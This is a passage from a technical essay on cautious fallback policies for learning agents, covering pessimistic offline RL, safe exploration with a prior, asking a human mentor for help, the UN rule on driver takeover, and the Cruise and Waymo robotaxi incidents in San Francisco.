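*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls penalties based only on the number of recordings overly pessimistic, and favours penalties that also depend on how much the results vary. If the nine swerves all went almost equally well, their penalty would be smaller and swerving might score highest. This is efficient on average, but it seems risky for a default policy. A manoeuvre that overturns the car once in 50 attempts has an 83% chance of going well nine times in a row, and the variation in those nine results would not reveal the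 danger.

Even if nobody crashed in 900 attempts at braking, a designer can be 95% confident only that the risk of a crash is below about one in 300 per attempt. That bound is far too high for a default that may take over thousands of times an hour.

The guarantee also requires the recorded rewards and next states to come from the environment that the default will face. Logs of braking on dry roads don't meet this condition if the default will have to brake on ice. The guarantee doesn't restrict how the people or programs that produced the logs chose their actions.

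### Lowering the value of unrecorded actions

A reliable Γ is hard to compute for a large neural network. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by building pessimism into the training objective. Their network learns a value $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action by minimising

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a,s'\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\big] .$$

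The last term is the ordinary one, which fits the values to a target *y*, the recorded reward plus the estimated value of the next state. The part in large brackets, the conservative objective, lowers the values of actions that the current policy π favours and raises the values of actions in the record. If the policy chooses an action exactly as often as that action appears in the record, the two effects cancel. The weight α sets how strongly the objective discourages departures from the record.

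Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the policy's estimated value is very probably no higher than its true value. They also show that the method amounts to choosing the policy that maximises

$$J_{\mathcal{D}}(\pi) - \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\hat{\pi}_{\mathcal{D}}(a|s)} - 1\right)\right] ,$$

where $J_{\mathcal{D}}(\pi)$ is the policy's return in a world that behaves exactly like the record, and γ again gives later rewards less weight. The fraction keeps the policy in-distribution. It compares how often the policy takes an action with how often the record shows it. In the driving game, the sum is about 0.1 for a policy that always presses nothing, 11 for one that always brakes and 1,211 for one that always swerves. For an action missing from the record, it is infinite.

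Treating the game as a single decision, the best policies under this formula are:

| α | Press nothing | Brake | Swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 91% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 33% | 0.4% |

A small α allows some swerving despite the thin evidence. A large α pulls the policy towards imitation, so it does nothing two-thirds of the time, as the beginners did. The same large α would be harmless if the data came from good drivers.

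In 2020, Kumar and colleagues tested the method on simulated bodies that learn to run, using records of expert behaviour, both alone and mixed with random behaviour. A score of 100 roughly matches an expert's.

| Body | Imitation, expert record | Conservative Q-learning, expert record | Imitation, mixed record | Conservative Q-learning, mixed record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 107.0 | 104.8 | 1.3 | 92.5 |
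| One-legged hopper | 109.0 | 109.9 | 10.1 | 110.5 |
| Two-legged walker | 125.7 | 153.9 | 0.7 | 91.1 |

These scores are out of date, but the pattern still helps with choosing a method. Imitation is adequate if every operator in the logs was competent, but if some were not, the default needs a method that takes the results of their actions into account.

All three methods evaluate actions in recorded states. They give much less guidance in unfamiliar states, and a handover can easily leave the agent in one.

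### Counting what waiting costs

The training objective determines whether a pessimistic default will wait too much. Suppose a delivery robot is standing in front of an open lift when its main policy starts a computation that won't finish before the doors close. Rolling into the lift incurs an energy penalty of 0.1, and standing still incurs none. If the objective counts only the rewards during the computation, the default will learn to stand still, no matter how many successful lift rides the training data contains.

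To account for lost opportunities, the objective should also include the value of the situation in which the main policy regains control, as Muppidi and colleagues' formula for the gate does. If the delivery is worth 10 to a robot inside the lift and 6 to one that has missed it, rolling in scores 9.9 and standing still scores 6, ignoring the small discount for time.

The pessimistic penalty then applies to the whole score and, since the values now run to 10, is set at $10/\sqrt{n}$ for an action recorded $n$ times. With 100 recordings of rolling in and 10,000 of standing still, the scores are 8.9 and 5.9, so the robot enters the lift. With only four recordings of rolling in, its score drops to 4.9 and the robot waits. That caution is reasonable and more data would remove it, but data would not help a robot whose objective ignored what happens after the wait.

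A single score can also make the default too bold. If a crash counts as −100 and a shortcut gains 1, the default will accept a 0.5% risk of a crash to take the shortcut. Designers can avoid such trades by keeping harm out of the reward and setting a separate limit on it.

### A cautious policy to fall back on

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Its algorithm, SOOPER, lets an agent learn on a real machine with a cautious policy, called the prior, as a backup. A designer can train the prior on recorded data or in a simulator, penalising it for entering situations that the data or the simulator covers poorly. The agent receives rewards for its task and, separately, costs for events such as collisions. Its expected total cost in each episode must stay within a budget *d*.

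The agent also learns a model of the machine, made up of several neural networks. Where their predictions disagree, the model is uncertain, and σ measures the disagreement. Before each action, SOOPER estimates the cost of taking that action and then following the prior from there on:

$$Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\big(c(s_k,a_k) + \lambda\,\|\sigma(s_k,a_k)\|\big)\right] .$$

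The first term in the sum is the predicted cost. The second is an extra charge for uncertainty, and λ sets its size. If $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far in the episode, the learning policy may act only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d .$$

If the cost so far plus an action's estimated future cost exceeds the budget, the agent follows the prior policy instead. With a budget of 10, a cost of 4 so far and no discounting, the agent may take an action with an estimated future cost of 5 but not one with an estimated future cost of 7.

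SOOPER's check is similar to Bastani's shield, which also checks that a backup can take over after the proposed action. SOOPER replaces the exact model with a learned one and the guaranteed safe route with a limit on expected cost. Its check should also work when the main policy is late. $Q_c$ assumes that the prior stays in control after the next action, so the agent would not exceed the budget even if the main policy never responded again. The prior would have to run independently and start on time, and the experiments did not test delays in the main policy.

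Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, including the first. The proof assumes that the machine's behaviour is smooth, its random disturbances follow a bell curve and the model's margins of error are reliable. Most importantly, it assumes that the prior is already safe in every environment consistent with what the designer knows at the start. SOOPER can therefore improve a safe default, but it has to be given one to start with.

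A limit on expected cost is also weaker than a limit on the chance of entering a trap. If a collision has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, one episode in 100 may end in a collision. Each episode also starts from scratch, which assumes that the machine can be reset. Wendl and colleagues list as open problems both stricter limits on particular states and learning without resets.

The learning policy trains in simulation on the learned model. A simulated run ends when the prior would take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of what the prior would have earned from that point. The agent therefore gains by avoiding the prior only where a more rewarding course passes the safety check. It also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. This optimism would be dangerous on the real machine without the safety check, but within the check's limits it helps the agent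 explore. If the machine's behaviour is simple enough to learn, the average reward lost per episode, compared with the best safe policy, provably shrinks towards zero.

### The race car and the simulated tests

The most direct evidence comes from a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second. It had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them or leaving the arena. Collisions counted toward a safety limit and were weighted by the car's energy, so faster crashes counted more. The car's controls and the cameras tracking it both had delays. The prior policy came from a simple simulator. Over five repetitions, the car stayed within the safety limit throughout learning and finished with about twice the prior policy's reward.

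Wendl and colleagues repeated the experiment with a prior trained on 25,000 recorded steps from the real car, roughly ten minutes of driving. They penalised this prior's reward and cost wherever its model was uncertain. The car again stayed within the limit while its reward rose. This is good evidence that a short record can produce a usable fallback, at least for a small car in a fixed arena. But the record was favourable because the cautious policy from the simulator had driven the car.

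In five simulated tasks, where the prior had trained on a slightly different machine, SOOPER stayed within the limit every time. No other method that did so earned clearly more. Wendl and colleagues also changed parts of the algorithm one at a time:

- **The charge for uncertainty.** In a task that involved swinging up a pole on a cart, a higher λ made the agent keep to the limit more consistently and cost little reward. Lower values of λ gave higher rewards.
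- **The caution of the prior.** In a navigation task, they used three priors trained to cope with different gaps between simulation and reality. All three led to similarly good final policies within the limit, although they started from different levels of reward.
- **A hand-written backup.** In a navigation task with a smaller goal than the prior had trained on, a backup that simply braked also kept the robot within the limit. The robot learned more slowly with it than with the learned prior.
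- **Ending simulated runs at the fallback.** Without this rule, the agent kept triggering the prior and incurred higher costs.

The second result is limited because all three priors were cautious enough for their gaps. It shows that extra caution in the prior need not limit the final policy, but an overconfident prior would break the assumption behind the guarantee. The braking result suggests that a learned prior may mainly improve performance, since a simple backup can be just as safe where stopping is safe.

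### Harm compared with what?

SOOPER counts a collision as harm whatever else the agent could have done. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define harm by comparison. An action harms an individual if the outcome is worse than that individual would have had with a reference action. For people in state *x*, the harm rate of action *a* compared with reference action *a′* is

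$$\mathrm{HR}(x;a,a') = \Pr\big(Y(a) < Y(a') \mid x\big) ,$$

where $Y(a)$ is the outcome under action *a*. The algorithm subtracts the harm rate, multiplied by a weight *w*, from the outcome:

$$R(a) = Y(a) - w\,\mathrm{HR}(x;a,a') .$$

In the paper's opening example, four patients each receive either surgery or medication at two points in time. Giving everyone surgery both times produces the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Switching to medication at the second point lowers the total to 29 and cuts the harm rate from a half to a quarter.

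The definition handles the car on a winding road better than Turner and colleagues' penalty does. If the reference action is to do nothing, steering almost never leads to a worse outcome, so it carries almost no harm penalty. Doing nothing has a harm rate of zero by definition, but it still scores badly because the score also includes the outcome, which here is a crash, and lost opportunities count for the same reason.

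Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same individual. If a patient has surgery, we can't see what medication would have done. Li, Wu and Shi therefore assume a correlation between the two outcomes, which cannot be estimated from the data, and recommend trying several values. The assumed value can greatly change the estimated harm. Suppose that swerving has an average outcome of 0.9 and braking 0.7, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. Under their formula for normally distributed outcomes, swerving leaves 24% of drivers worse off than braking would if the outcomes are uncorrelated, but only about 1% if the correlation is 0.9.

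SOOPER's definition seems the safer of the two for a default policy. A crushed egg is a permanent loss even if the reference action would also have crushed it. If the reference action is bad, comparing against it could fail to count a crash that a third action would have prevented.

### Does pessimism paralyse the agent?

A default that avoids everything uncertain can end up doing very little, as happened in the driving game when a strong conservative objective was applied to a record full of inaction. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the scores of conservative Q-learning fell on two of the running tasks as the share of random behaviour in the record rose. In both cases, the objective pulled the policy towards whatever the record contained most of, so before choosing α, a designer should check what the operators were doing.

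A penalty that is too large causes a different problem in pessimistic value iteration. If the penalty in the driving game were 30 times as large, all three actions would have a value of zero after step 3, so the algorithm would not rank braking above the other two.

Moderate pessimism costs much less. Li, Wu and Shi measured the trade-off on monthly data for 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over five years, with four possible treatments. These are their results with uncorrelated outcomes:

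| Policy | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments in the record | 3.345 | 0.383 |
| Learned, no harm penalty | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| Learned, weight 3 | 5.324 | 0.122 |
| Learned, weight 5 | 5.112 | 0.081 |
| Learned, weight 7 | 5.095 | 0.065 |

A weight of 3 cut the harm rate by more than half and the average outcome by 12%. Even with a weight of 7, the policy did far better than the recorded treatments on both measures. Under other assumed correlations, a weight of 7 lowered the harm rate by 71 to 76% and the average outcome by 16 to 19%. These figures are estimates from the record, since no patient received the new treatments. The harm rates also depend on the assumed correlation. The results show the effects of caution about harm rather than caution about thin data, but they show that a cautious policy can remain active and useful.

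A cautious default also reduces performance more when it runs more often. SOOPER's car could double the prior's reward because the learning policy took over wherever the check allowed it. If a Game Boy agent leaves 98.6% of frames to its default, a timid default would reduce its performance almost as much as if it ran on every frame. Such an agent has more to gain from better data, in which competent operators handle the situations where the main policy is slow.

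More recordings of the same behaviour won't help if none of them contains an acceptable action for the situation. A pessimistic default can then choose only among bad or unknown options, so somebody who knows a better one has to supply it.

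## The case for handing control to a person

A person who knows the task can supply an action missing from the recorded data and can warn the agent about a trap that trial and error would reveal too late. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue that high-stakes AI systems need a designated supervisor for this purpose, such as a doctor who oversees AI doctors or a driver who can take over a robotic vehicle in an emergency.

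Robots that learn by practice already depend on people to rescue them from states they can't leave unaided, such as one in which the robot's arm has pushed an object off the table. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that learns to recognise and avoid these states. If the robot ends up in one anyway, it calls for help. These states aren't traps in the sense used here, because a person can put the object back. To prevent a permanent loss, the agent has to ask before it makes the mistake, and theorists have worked out how often it would have to do so.

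### Ruling out dangerous worlds

In Kosoy's method, delegative reinforcement learning, the mentor takes an action on the agent's behalf while the agent watches. The agent begins with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes how the world works and how the mentor behaves. Kosoy assumes that the mentor never takes an action that leads into a trap, and that in every state it has at least a small probability of taking the best long-term action. The algorithm then works as follows:

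1. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, favouring the more probable ones, and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, it goes through all the hypotheses it still considers possible. If the mentor would never take that action under one of them, the agent delegates the step.
3. It updates the probabilities after each step and discards any hypothesis that has become too improbable.

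In Kosoy's two-state example, the agent doesn't know whether *a* or *b* leads to the trap. It would like to try *a*, but doing so could lose it all future reward, so it delegates to the mentor, who would never take an action that leads to the trap. When the mentor takes *a*, the agent can rule out the hypothesis that *a* leads to the trap and use *a* from then on without asking again.

In Kosoy's analysis, the discount factor γ sets how far ahead the agent plans, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. The number of delegations grows as the fourth root of that horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times as long needs only about ten times as many. The average loss per step shrinks towards zero even if the mentor is mediocre, because the mentor only has to take the best action occasionally.

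The method is less convincing when the list of hypotheses is long. In Kosoy's bound, 100 times as many hypotheses can mean more than 1,000 times as many questions. The agent may also discard the true hypothesis after a run of misleading evidence. And it is hard to see how a designer could write a finite list of hypotheses for a city street and be confident that it included the true one.

### Assuming the worst about the unfamiliar

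*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) replaces the finite list with an infinite set of world models, which can cover every world a computer program could simulate. Each model predicts the agent's next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. The agent gives every model a starting weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which favours models that predicted the evidence well.

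The agent then ranks the models by weight and keeps the most probable ones until their weights add up to more than a chosen share of the total. Cohen and Hutter write this share as β, which already stands for the default policy here, so the formulas below use κ. The agent follows the policy with the best worst case among the models it has kept:

$$\pi^{\kappa} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\kappa}} V_\nu^{\pi} .$$

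$\mathcal{M}^{\kappa}$ is the set of models it has kept, and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the reward that policy π would earn if model ν were true, on a scale from 0 to 1. In an invented example, the agent can carry on as before or press an unfamiliar button:

| World model | Weight | Value of carrying on | Value of pressing the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0 |

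With κ = 0.95, the agent keeps models A and B. Pressing the button has a value of at least 0.8 under both, so the agent presses it. With κ = 0.99, the agent also keeps model C, in which pressing the button is disastrous. The worst-case value of pressing falls to 0, so the agent carries on without pressing. This agent considers complete models of the world in which an action turns out badly, whereas pessimistic methods for recorded data subtract a penalty from each estimate separately.

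An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor to learn from. At each step, it decides whether to defer as follows:

1. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current weights.
2. It calculates *X*, the value of letting that mentor act in that world.
3. It compares *X* with *Y*, the worst-case value of its own best policy, and draws a random positive number *Z*.
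4. If $X > Y + Z$, or if *Y* is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

The larger the mentor's possible advantage over the agent, the more likely the agent is to defer. If the cautious agent in the example draws a mentor worth 0.7, the mentor's advantage is 0.2. With *Z* spread evenly between 0 and 2, one of Cohen and Hutter's suggestions, the agent defers 10% of the time.

### Respecting precedent

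Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event *E*, the probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time, at any point in its existence, is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\kappa}{c_E\,w(\mu)} .$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the starting weight of the true world μ. The constant $c_E$ comes from an imaginary twin of μ that behaves identically until *E* happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until *E* happens, no evidence can distinguish the two worlds, so the twin's weight stays a fixed fraction, $c_E$, of μ's weight. If κ is high enough, the agent keeps the twin in its set, so the worst-case value of causing *E* is zero. The agent then chooses something else, or defers to the mentor if every option is worth zero.

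The designers don't have to list the disasters they want to prevent, or even be able to recognise them. *E* only has to be an event that some program could detect within certain limits on time and memory, and nobody has to write that program. This is a great advantage over a shield or a cost limit, which requires somebody to say what counts as harm.

This guarantee requires extreme caution. Suppose the true world starts with a weight of 0.01 and the twin has a thousandth of that. To keep the risk of causing *E* below 1%, the agent has to set κ at 0.9999999, and so prepare for models it considers very improbable. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose all the actions at first, so that the evidence raises the weight of the true world. If that weight reached 0.5, the agent could ignore models with 50 times as much total weight and keep the same guarantee.

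The theorem also applies equally to harmful and helpful events. If a lorry suddenly blocks the road, both crashing and swerving onto the verge may be unprecedented. A sufficiently pessimistic agent then finds a worst case of zero for either action and defers to the mentor, who has perhaps a second to answer.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy becomes at least as valuable as its mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. In one of their examples, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads gives twice the reward. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. But these results assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are among those the agent considers, and they set no limit on how long the learning takes. The agent is also an idealisation, since nobody could compute its worst cases in a complex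 environment, least of all in real time.

### Asking when nothing similar has come up

Plaut and colleagues replace beliefs about entire worlds with a measure of similarity between situations. The agent's payoff at each step is its probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and it tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its overall probability of avoiding catastrophe. It never sees the payoffs, because in practice one can observe whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. Its only feedback is the action the mentor chooses when the agent asks.

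To know when to ask, the agent needs what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization:

$$\big|\,\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\,\big| \le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert .$$

In this formula, $\mu$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and *L* is a constant. If the mentor recommended an action in situation *s′*, the extra danger of using the same action in *s* is at most *L* times the distance between the two situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a later paper by the same group, gives the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres probably call for the same treatment. If the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, the measure of distance has to reflect that.

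Similarity alone isn't enough to keep an agent safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that gradually stops asking its mentor for help can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. They describe each situation by a number between 0 and 1 and divide that range into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent predict which is safe in the next. With *L* = 1, an agent that takes a million steps across 100,000 sections and asks 10,000 questions will ask none in at least 90% of the sections. It has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of 2.5 in a million, so the probability of a catastrophe over the full run is about two in three.

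The mentor's policy therefore has to be simple enough to learn from examples. If it is, Plaut and colleagues' algorithm succeeds. It uses a standard learning method to predict what the mentor would do, and it asks the mentor at random now and then to keep the predictions accurate. It also asks whenever the mentor has never recommended the predicted action in a sufficiently similar situation.

The random questions limit how often the agent is wrong, and the similarity rule limits how much harm each error can do. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the rates in the later paper imply that an agent whose situations vary along one dimension makes about 32 mistakes in a million steps. Each mistake adds at most *L*/1,000 to the risk of catastrophe, so with *L* = 1 the total is at most about 3%. Over 100 million steps, this limit falls to 1%, because the similarity rule is stricter for an agent meant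 to run longer.

The number of questions depends heavily on *n*, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. It grows in proportion to $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where *T* is the number of steps:

| Dimensions | Questions in a million steps | Share of steps | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% | $10^{8}$ |
| 3 | 178,000 | 18% | $10^{16}$ |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |

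With ten dimensions, the agent would in practice always need supervision. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* acknowledges that these rates are barely low enough to count as self-sufficiency when *n* is large. It suggests giving the agent recorded data at the start, so that it wouldn't have to ask about every kind of situation. The algorithm also has to measure similarity perfectly, and reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still an unsolved problem.

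The later paper's main advance is to cover reward as well as safety. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and follows a separate path. If the agent falls into a trap, all the reward the mentor later receives counts against it. Many earlier analyses would count the agent as successful if it made the best of the trap. The paper splits the agent's loss into two parts, one from being in worse states than the mentor and one from taking worse actions in those states. If the total probability of catastrophe shrinks towards zero, the average loss per step does too.

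### The answer comes too late

In all these methods, the mentor responds before the environment changes. Cohen and Hutter's mentor chooses the action within the same step, and so does Kosoy's. Plaut and colleagues' agent sees the situation, asks, receives the answer and acts in one step. But a person needs time to notice a request, understand the scene and reply, and a default policy is in control until then.

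This gap undermines the guarantees. Cohen and Hutter's theorem exempts steps on which the mentor chooses the action, because it assumes the mentor can be trusted. If the default acts on those steps instead, the theorem doesn't rule out that it will cause *E*. In Plaut and colleagues' setting, every question adds a risk. Suppose the default has a one-in-10,000 chance of entering a trap during each wait. The agent in the first row of the table asks 32,000 questions in a million steps, so its chance of getting through all the waits is about 4%. Longer runs are riskier because the number of questions keeps rising, even though the share of steps with a question falls.

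A designer can restore the guarantee by having the agent ask earlier. If the person may take up to *W* steps to answer, the agent should ask only in states where the safe waiting time is at least that long, $K_\delta(s) \ge W$. The value of δ must be small enough for the number of questions the agent will ask. The agent also needs a safe way to continue if no answer comes.

A distant mentor's answer may be out of date by the time it arrives. "Steer left now" is useless after three seconds, while "treat this junction as a four-way stop" stays valid as long as the traffic lights are off. The mentor can therefore help more by interpreting a situation than by controlling the agent directly.

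### How road vehicles handle the wait

UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping systems on motorways, explicitly covers the wait for a driver to take over. It dates from 2020 and originally applied at speeds up to 60 km/h, but an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h. The system steers and brakes by itself, but a driver must stay in the seat and be available to take over.

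If the system can't continue, it issues a transition demand, a warning to the driver to take control. It keeps driving in the meantime and must make the warning more urgent within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, the system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a halt, usually in its own lane and at no more than about 4 m/s². After a severe fault, the system can begin this manoeuvre immediately.

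For an event the system knows about in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop even if the driver never reacts. At 60 km/h, the car travels 167 metres in ten seconds and needs another 35 to brake, so the system must issue the demand at least 202 metres ahead. At 130 km/h, the distance is about 524 metres. This applies the condition $K_\delta(s) \ge W$, with a braking manoeuvre as the backup.

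The system can't ask a person to take over before a sudden event, and the regulation requires it to brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. The person's role is therefore limited to problems that develop slowly. The regulation also treats standing still in a motorway lane as an acceptable outcome, which is doubtful in fast traffic or just after a bend.

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, so any human help has to come from a remote operator. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned seven American companies about their remote operators, including about connection delays. It concluded that driverless cars need much more rigorous safeguards for remote assistance than cars with a human backup at the wheel. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Markey then asked the national road safety regulator to investigate.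 Two incidents in San Francisco show what a car's fallback behavior can do while the operator is absent or busy.

### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had programmed its cars to pull over after certain kinds of collision so they wouldn't block traffic. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it. The car travelled about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7 miles an hour before it stopped again, according to the order in which California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The woman suffered serious injuries.

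Cruise explained the error in its November recall report to the national regulator. The software had classed the collision as a side impact and therefore made the car pull over. That response was safe only if the classification was correct and nobody was under the car. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and changed it so that a car would remain stationary after a crash like this one. It estimated that, without the change, a similar event with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would cover that distance in roughly two and a half weeks to six months.

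Once the car had stopped, there was time to contact a person, because waiting was far less dangerous than moving. That person might have worked out where the pedestrian was. A better default after a collision with a person is to stay still until somebody confirms that the car can move. On an ordinary street, that would block a lane for a few minutes.

### San Francisco, December 2025

Waymo's cars had a cautious default of this kind, which failed in a different way when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo gives its account in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that they have chosen the safest course. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a sudden rise in these requests, which created a backlog, and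 the late replies added to congestion on streets that were already jammed.

Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. When city officials asked residents to stay off the roads, Waymo paused its service in the area. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves so they wouldn't obstruct emergency vehicles.

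Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and the requests had worked in smaller outages. The arrangement depended on requests being rare enough for somebody to answer each one quickly. Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively, and has promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for police and fire crews. Its account doesn't include how many cars stalled or for how long, so outsiders can't judge how much of the congestion they caused.

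Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. These agents advise the car's software but don't drive, so even when a person answers, the car still has to work out and carry out the manoeuvre itself.

### Twenty operators and a thousand cars

A hypothetical fleet shows how quickly a backlog can grow. A thousand cars share 20 operators, who spend 30 seconds on each request, so they can clear 40 a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends one request every 100 minutes, which makes 10 requests a minute across the fleet. If the requests are independent, the chance that all 20 operators are busy when one arrives is about one in three million. Engineers testing one car would occasionally see it stand still for half a minute and could reasonably call that safe.

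Then the power fails, and every five minutes each car reaches a dark junction and requests confirmation. The fleet now sends 200 requests a minute. The operators still clear only 40, so the backlog grows by 160 a minute. After one minute, a new request waits about four minutes for an answer.

The backlog grows more slowly over time only because stopped cars don't send new requests. It levels off when about 800 cars are stopped and the other 200 together send 40 requests a minute. Each stop then lasts about 20 minutes, 40 times as long as in the test.

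During the power cut, a waiting car is also more likely to have other waiting cars around it. Other drivers can usually get round one stopped car but may not be able to get round ten. On an ordinary day, each car in the invented fleet is waiting for an answer 0.5% of the time. If the waits are independent, the chance that ten particular cars are all waiting at once is about one in $10^{23}$. During the power cut, when 80% of the fleet is waiting, it is about one in nine. In a commentary on the real outage, Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Operators might have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

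A default that is safe for one agent can fail when something affects many agents at once. The safe waiting time measured with one car holds only if the other cars keep moving and an operator is free. A power cut removes both conditions for the whole fleet, and a storm or a faulty software update could do the same. If the mobile network fails, no requests reach the operators, however many are on duty.

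Under Regulation 157, every car has its own driver, so a thousand simultaneous transition demands are no harder to answer than one. A driverless fleet could match this only by giving up most of the savings from having no drivers. The hypothetical fleet would need 100 operators to keep up during the power cut, and about 95 of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

Waymo's remedy is to have its cars send fewer questions. In the hypothetical fleet, the backlog would disappear if each car sent at most one question every 25 minutes. But the questions are meant to check the car's decisions, and a car that sends fewer of them may go ahead when its decision is wrong.

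Alternatively, each car could park by itself if nobody answered within, say, a minute. Passengers would still wait, but the cars wouldn't block the junctions. Engineers would have to test this default with the whole fleet at once, because a street with space for one car to park may not have space for 50.

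## When waiting can be undone and when it cannot

Doing nothing is a harmless default when the environment lets the agent make up for the delay later. Recent experiments show that the same no-op can delay the agent by a few seconds in one state and make it fail the whole task in another, sometimes within a single game.

### Pokémon Blue and Tetris

Riemer and colleagues tested their agents on two Game Boy games with the no-op as the default. In Pokémon Blue, a battle waits until the player chooses a move, so even a very slow player can finish the game. In Tetris, the pieces keep falling, and a player can't move a piece that has landed in the wrong place.

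The Pokémon experiments divided the game into 295 battles and 93 encounters with wild creatures. An agent had to win each battle or catch each creature before it could go on. The experiments compared agents that used staggered copies of a network with two sequential agents. One of the sequential agents acted before it learned, as did the better of the two programs that controlled the arm above the egg. With 100 million parameters, the staggered agent progressed much faster than the sequential ones. With 1 million or 10 million, its advantage was smaller. The game can take up to 17 frames to respond to a button, which is longer than either of the smaller networks needs to choose a button.

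When progress was measured per button press instead of per hour, the difference between the staggered and sequential agents was no longer statistically significant. The slow agent made about as much progress with each press but made fewer presses. This is what one would expect if waiting only loses time.

In Tetris, the agents first learned from one human game, which included 16,000 frames with a button pressed, and then played 2,000 games themselves. To isolate the effect of timing, Riemer and colleagues gave every agent the same small network and imposed the delays of a larger one. Sequential agents did no better than random play, even with the delays of a 1-million-parameter network. Staggered agents scored much higher, including at delays typical of a billion-parameter network.

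The fastest sequential agent's failure at Tetris is puzzling. If it acted as often as the Pokémon agent of the same size, it acted 12 times a second, and people play Tetris well with far fewer decisions. Part of the reason is probably that the agents played badly. Riemer and colleagues say that the agents remained well below human level in both games because the games are hard to explore and the agents had limited time to learn them. The rules of Tetris are therefore better evidence than these scores that waiting does lasting damage in that game.

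Tests on three Atari games, run at 60 frames a second, gave mixed results. In Krull, which is fairly predictable, staggered agents beat the human score despite long delays. In Boxing, where the opponent moves unpredictably, a delay of just three frames made human-level play very difficult. Staggered agents hardly use the default, so these losses came from outdated actions. A low score doesn't prove that a loss was permanent, since a boxer can win back points. Riemer and colleagues expect that the tolerance of delay they found will not extend to more intricate, human-level play.

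### How a missed piece becomes a lost game

Riemer and colleagues write that inaction in Tetris leads to missed opportunities that the player can never overcome. If only the end of the game counts as a permanent loss, however, the danger builds up over several pieces. A good player can usually recover from one badly placed piece by clearing the rows above it.

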